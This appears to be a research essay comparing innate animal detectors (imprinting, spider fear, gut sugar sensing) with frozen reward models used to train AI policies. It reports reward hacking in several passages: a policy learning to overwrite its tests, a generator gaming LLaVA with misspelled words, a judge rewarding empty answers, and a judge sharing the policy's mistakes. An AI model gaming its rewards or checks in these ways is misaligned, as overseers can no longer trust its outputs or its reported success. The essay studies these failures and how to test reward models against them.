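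This result is much weaker evidence that brains do this. Training usually got stuck on a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 encoders and kept the one with the lowest loss, but an animal has only one brain. The innate table also came from the same source as the training text, a closer match than evolution could guarantee. Tables of pairs also grow quickly. Pickett and colleagues note that one for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries. Even at one byte each, it would hold about as much information as the whole human genome.

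Training has already linked a pretrained model's concepts to words, so an engineer can refer to kneeling by name. A frozen reward model also judges the policy's output, so it doesn't have to find anything inside the policy. Engineers therefore have no reason to imitate the crudeness of innate cues. But precise wording only helps if the score depends on all of it. When an instruction named the middle drawer, Robometer still rewarded opening the upper one, so engineers have to check what a score responds to.

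### What natural selection tested

Natural selection tests a detector together with the animal that learns from it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes how the animals of one generation take billions of learning steps between them, then die, and what they learned is lost. Differences in how well they reproduced slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation. Pope argues that evolution is a poor model of how AI systems gain abilities, but his description also fits innate detectors. A gene that affects a face detector spreads if the babies who learn with the detector's help later have more children. If young animals could easily satisfy a detector by doing something harmful, selection would tend to remove that detector.

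CLIP was not tested this way, because no policy was trying to raise its score during its training. Engineers could imitate natural selection by training a policy on each candidate reward and keeping the reward that led to the best true outcomes, but this would take a lot of compute. Gumbsch and colleagues' ten searches of 100 steps each could produce 1,000 instructions for a single task. If testing each instruction took as many training steps as teaching the simulated robot to kneel (10 million), the total would be 10 billion training steps.

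Luo and colleagues' test takes less compute because it uses only the starting policy's attempts. It can't reveal false positives that the starting policy never triggers, so a few full training runs would still be useful for the most promising candidates.

Natural selection tests a detector only in situations that an animal's ancestors met often enough to matter, which is why a beer bottle can still attract a beetle. A detector that misleads one chick in fifty can also spread if the other 49 do well. But an engineer who copies one policy onto thousands of robots copies its mistakes onto all of them, so a reward model may need to be more reliable than any innate detector had to be.

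### Sugar, sweeteners and the gut

Many innate signals, including pain and taste, come from an animal's own body and are often harder to fake than an image. Several of them can work together, as they do with sugar.

According to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, artificial sweeteners activate the same taste receptors as sugar but not a separate sugar-sensing circuit that runs from the gut to the brain. Mice without sweet receptors can still develop a strong preference for sugar. In a test described in *Learning of food preferences*, mice had two bottles for 48 hours, one with glucose and one with the sweetener acesulfame K. They drank similar amounts from both at first, but by the end they strongly preferred the glucose.

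The gut circuit works alongside the innate liking for sweetness. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that silencing either the nerve fibres from the gut or the brainstem neurons they excite stopped mice from learning to prefer sugar but left their attraction to sweet tastes intact. Taste makes sweet drinks attractive straight away, and the animal then learns from gut signals which ones contain sugar.

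The gut circuit makes mistakes too. MDG, a substance similar to glucose, activates the gut's glucose transporters, though the body can't use it for energy. In a two-bottle test like the one with glucose, mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener. But *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* found that mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose in the stomach to flavours paired with MDG. Glucose infused into the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but MDG did not. A further signal after absorption therefore seems to distinguish sugar the body can use from MDG.

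Researchers have not settled how the gut signal reaches the brain. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem, responded to sweeteners as well as sugars. *Learning of food preferences* notes that in several studies, cutting branches of this nerve below the diaphragm did not stop animals from learning to prefer flavours paired with glucose. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* says that the animal experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

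The mouse experiments support the idea that a fast signal that is easy to fool can guide behaviour at first, while a slower signal, closer to what matters, corrects the learner's response to it. Fu and colleagues' FuRL resembles this arrangement, with the image reward as the fast signal and the true reward as the slower one. Position and force sensors could provide the slower signal for many physical tasks.

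Direct feedback on outcomes is much harder to find for text than for the body. A patient may not find out for weeks whether medical advice was sound, and the policy that gave the advice never receives that result. Running a program tests it more directly than having a judge assess it, but Khalifa's study found that a policy can learn to overwrite the test. Bodily signals can fail in a similar way, as when a painkiller removes the pain without healing the injury.

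### Detectors that direct attention

Frozen reward models produce a score, whereas innate detectors also trigger reflexes and direct attention. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears. A simple learning rule would link the fear to the singer, because that is what the person was thinking about. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by turning the eyes towards the spider and forcing the person's thoughts onto it. He also proposes that the predictor that learns the fear updates only while the person is paying attention to what they see.

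A critic asked whether someone who saw a spider land on an exercise bike would then become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes partly agreed. He thinks the bike, the basement and the lighting would each become weak evidence of danger, usually too weak to notice, and that harmless encounters with other bikes would erase the association. Attention narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify the right one. Byrnes is less certain about this part of his theory than about the existence of the detectors.

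A single score at the end of an episode doesn't identify which actions earned it. When Sontakke and colleagues' robot twirled its wrist unnecessarily while opening a cabinet, the score couldn't distinguish the twirl from the useful movements. A frozen model could in principle also mark the moments or objects that mattered, and training could then update the policy only from those. Cloud and colleagues' method shows that a program can control which parts of a network learn from which data, though they did not test it against reward hacking.

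A detector is safer to use if it only directs attention, because the learner then gains nothing by triggering it. A newborn that turns towards three dark squares wastes only a glance. An engineer could likewise use a frozen model to choose which attempts a person should check, and train the policy only on the person's labels.

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, and the model flags 80 percent of the successes and 2 percent of the failures. The person has to check 278 attempts instead of 10,000 and finds 80 of the 100 successes. The 198 false positives take some time to check but earn no reward. The 20 missed successes are a bigger concern, because if they all used the same unusual method, the policy would never earn a reward for it. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged attempts would help reveal this.

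### How many attempts the learner gets

An animal has far fewer chances than a policy to stumble on a detector's errors. If a false positive turns up by chance once in every 10,000 attempts, the probability of meeting it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

If a reward source wrongly rewards 1 in 10,000 attempts, an animal that tries something 100 times in its life has about a 1 percent chance of meeting the error. A policy that writes 256 responses in each of 300 updates makes 76,800 attempts, so its chance is above 99.9 percent. It should meet the error about eight times, and each time the reward makes the error more likely to recur.

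This comparison leaves out some important differences in how animals learn. A chick imprints so quickly that one encounter with the wrong object may be enough. An animal with a good model of the world can search in its imagination. People also learn from one another, so for humans the relevant number of attempts may be that of a whole society. Once somebody had discovered an artificial sweetener, millions of others could buy it without discovering it themselves.

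What a policy learns also lasts longer than what an animal learns. Pope writes that what an animal learns dies with it, but engineers save a policy's weights and often start the next round of training from them, so a reward hack that survives one round can carry over into the next.

An innate detector's success in nature is therefore weak evidence that an equally accurate reward model would stay reliable over millions of attempts. The difference also weakens the argument from sensitive periods. A chick hardly has time in its first few days to over-optimise against its innate preference, so protection from reward hacking is probably not why the sensitive period ends. The case for limiting a frozen model's influence has to rest on experiments such as Gao and colleagues' rather than on imprinting. In those experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

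### Errors that the policy and reward model share

An animal's innate detectors and its learned knowledge come from largely separate sources. Selection shaped the detectors over many generations, while the animal learns from its own experience. The two aren't fully independent, since the detectors affect what the animal looks at, but a mistaken belief the animal acquires during its life can't get into its genes.

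A policy and its reward model often have much more in common than an innate detector and the learner it trains. They may have learned from the same websites, and may even come from the same model family. In Li and colleagues' experiment on empty answers, for example, the policy and the judge were both versions of Qwen.

Shared training data can make a judge confirm exactly the mistakes that a policy tends to make. Suppose a policy answers 20 percent of questions wrongly, and a judge without access to the correct answers accepts 10 percent of wrong answers at random. Then 2 percent of all responses are wrong but rewarded. Now suppose that half of the policy's mistakes come from misconceptions that the judge shares, and that it always accepts those. The figure becomes

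0.20 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.11

or 11 percent. The shared mistakes are also harder to train away, because the policy already produces them often and the judge rewards them every time.

Choosing a judge with very different training data is only a partial solution, because that data may not cover what the policy produces. RoboReward 8B, which was trained on videos of real robots, was a poor source of reward in the Meta-World simulation. A reward model needs enough training data from the policy's setting, but the labels should preferably come from another source, such as people or measurements of what actually happened.

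### Where the comparison still holds

Byrnes describes innate detectors as imperfect heuristics. A circuit that evolved because some spiders are venomous will also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it may miss a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. He warns against thinking of such a circuit as comparable to a modern image classifier, because it detects only simple patterns of blobs and movement.

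That warning limits the comparison, but frozen pretrained models still share a weakness with innate detectors despite being more complex. LLaVA can describe a photograph in sentences, which no three-blob detector could do, yet a generator raised the reward it got from LLaVA by putting misspelled words above a group of turtles. Both kinds of system are fixed and respond to features that were reliable in the conditions that shaped them, and they keep responding the same way when those features no longer indicate the same thing.

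The experimental method may be the most useful thing engineers can borrow from research on innate detectors. Biologists learned what attracts young birds by rearranging a stuffed fowl and exaggerating the features of a model bill, not by measuring how often the birds approached their parents. Luo and colleagues similarly changed the drawer named in Robometer's instruction. An engineer can test any frozen reward model the same way before training starts, first by removing the feature that should matter and then by exaggerating features that shouldn't.
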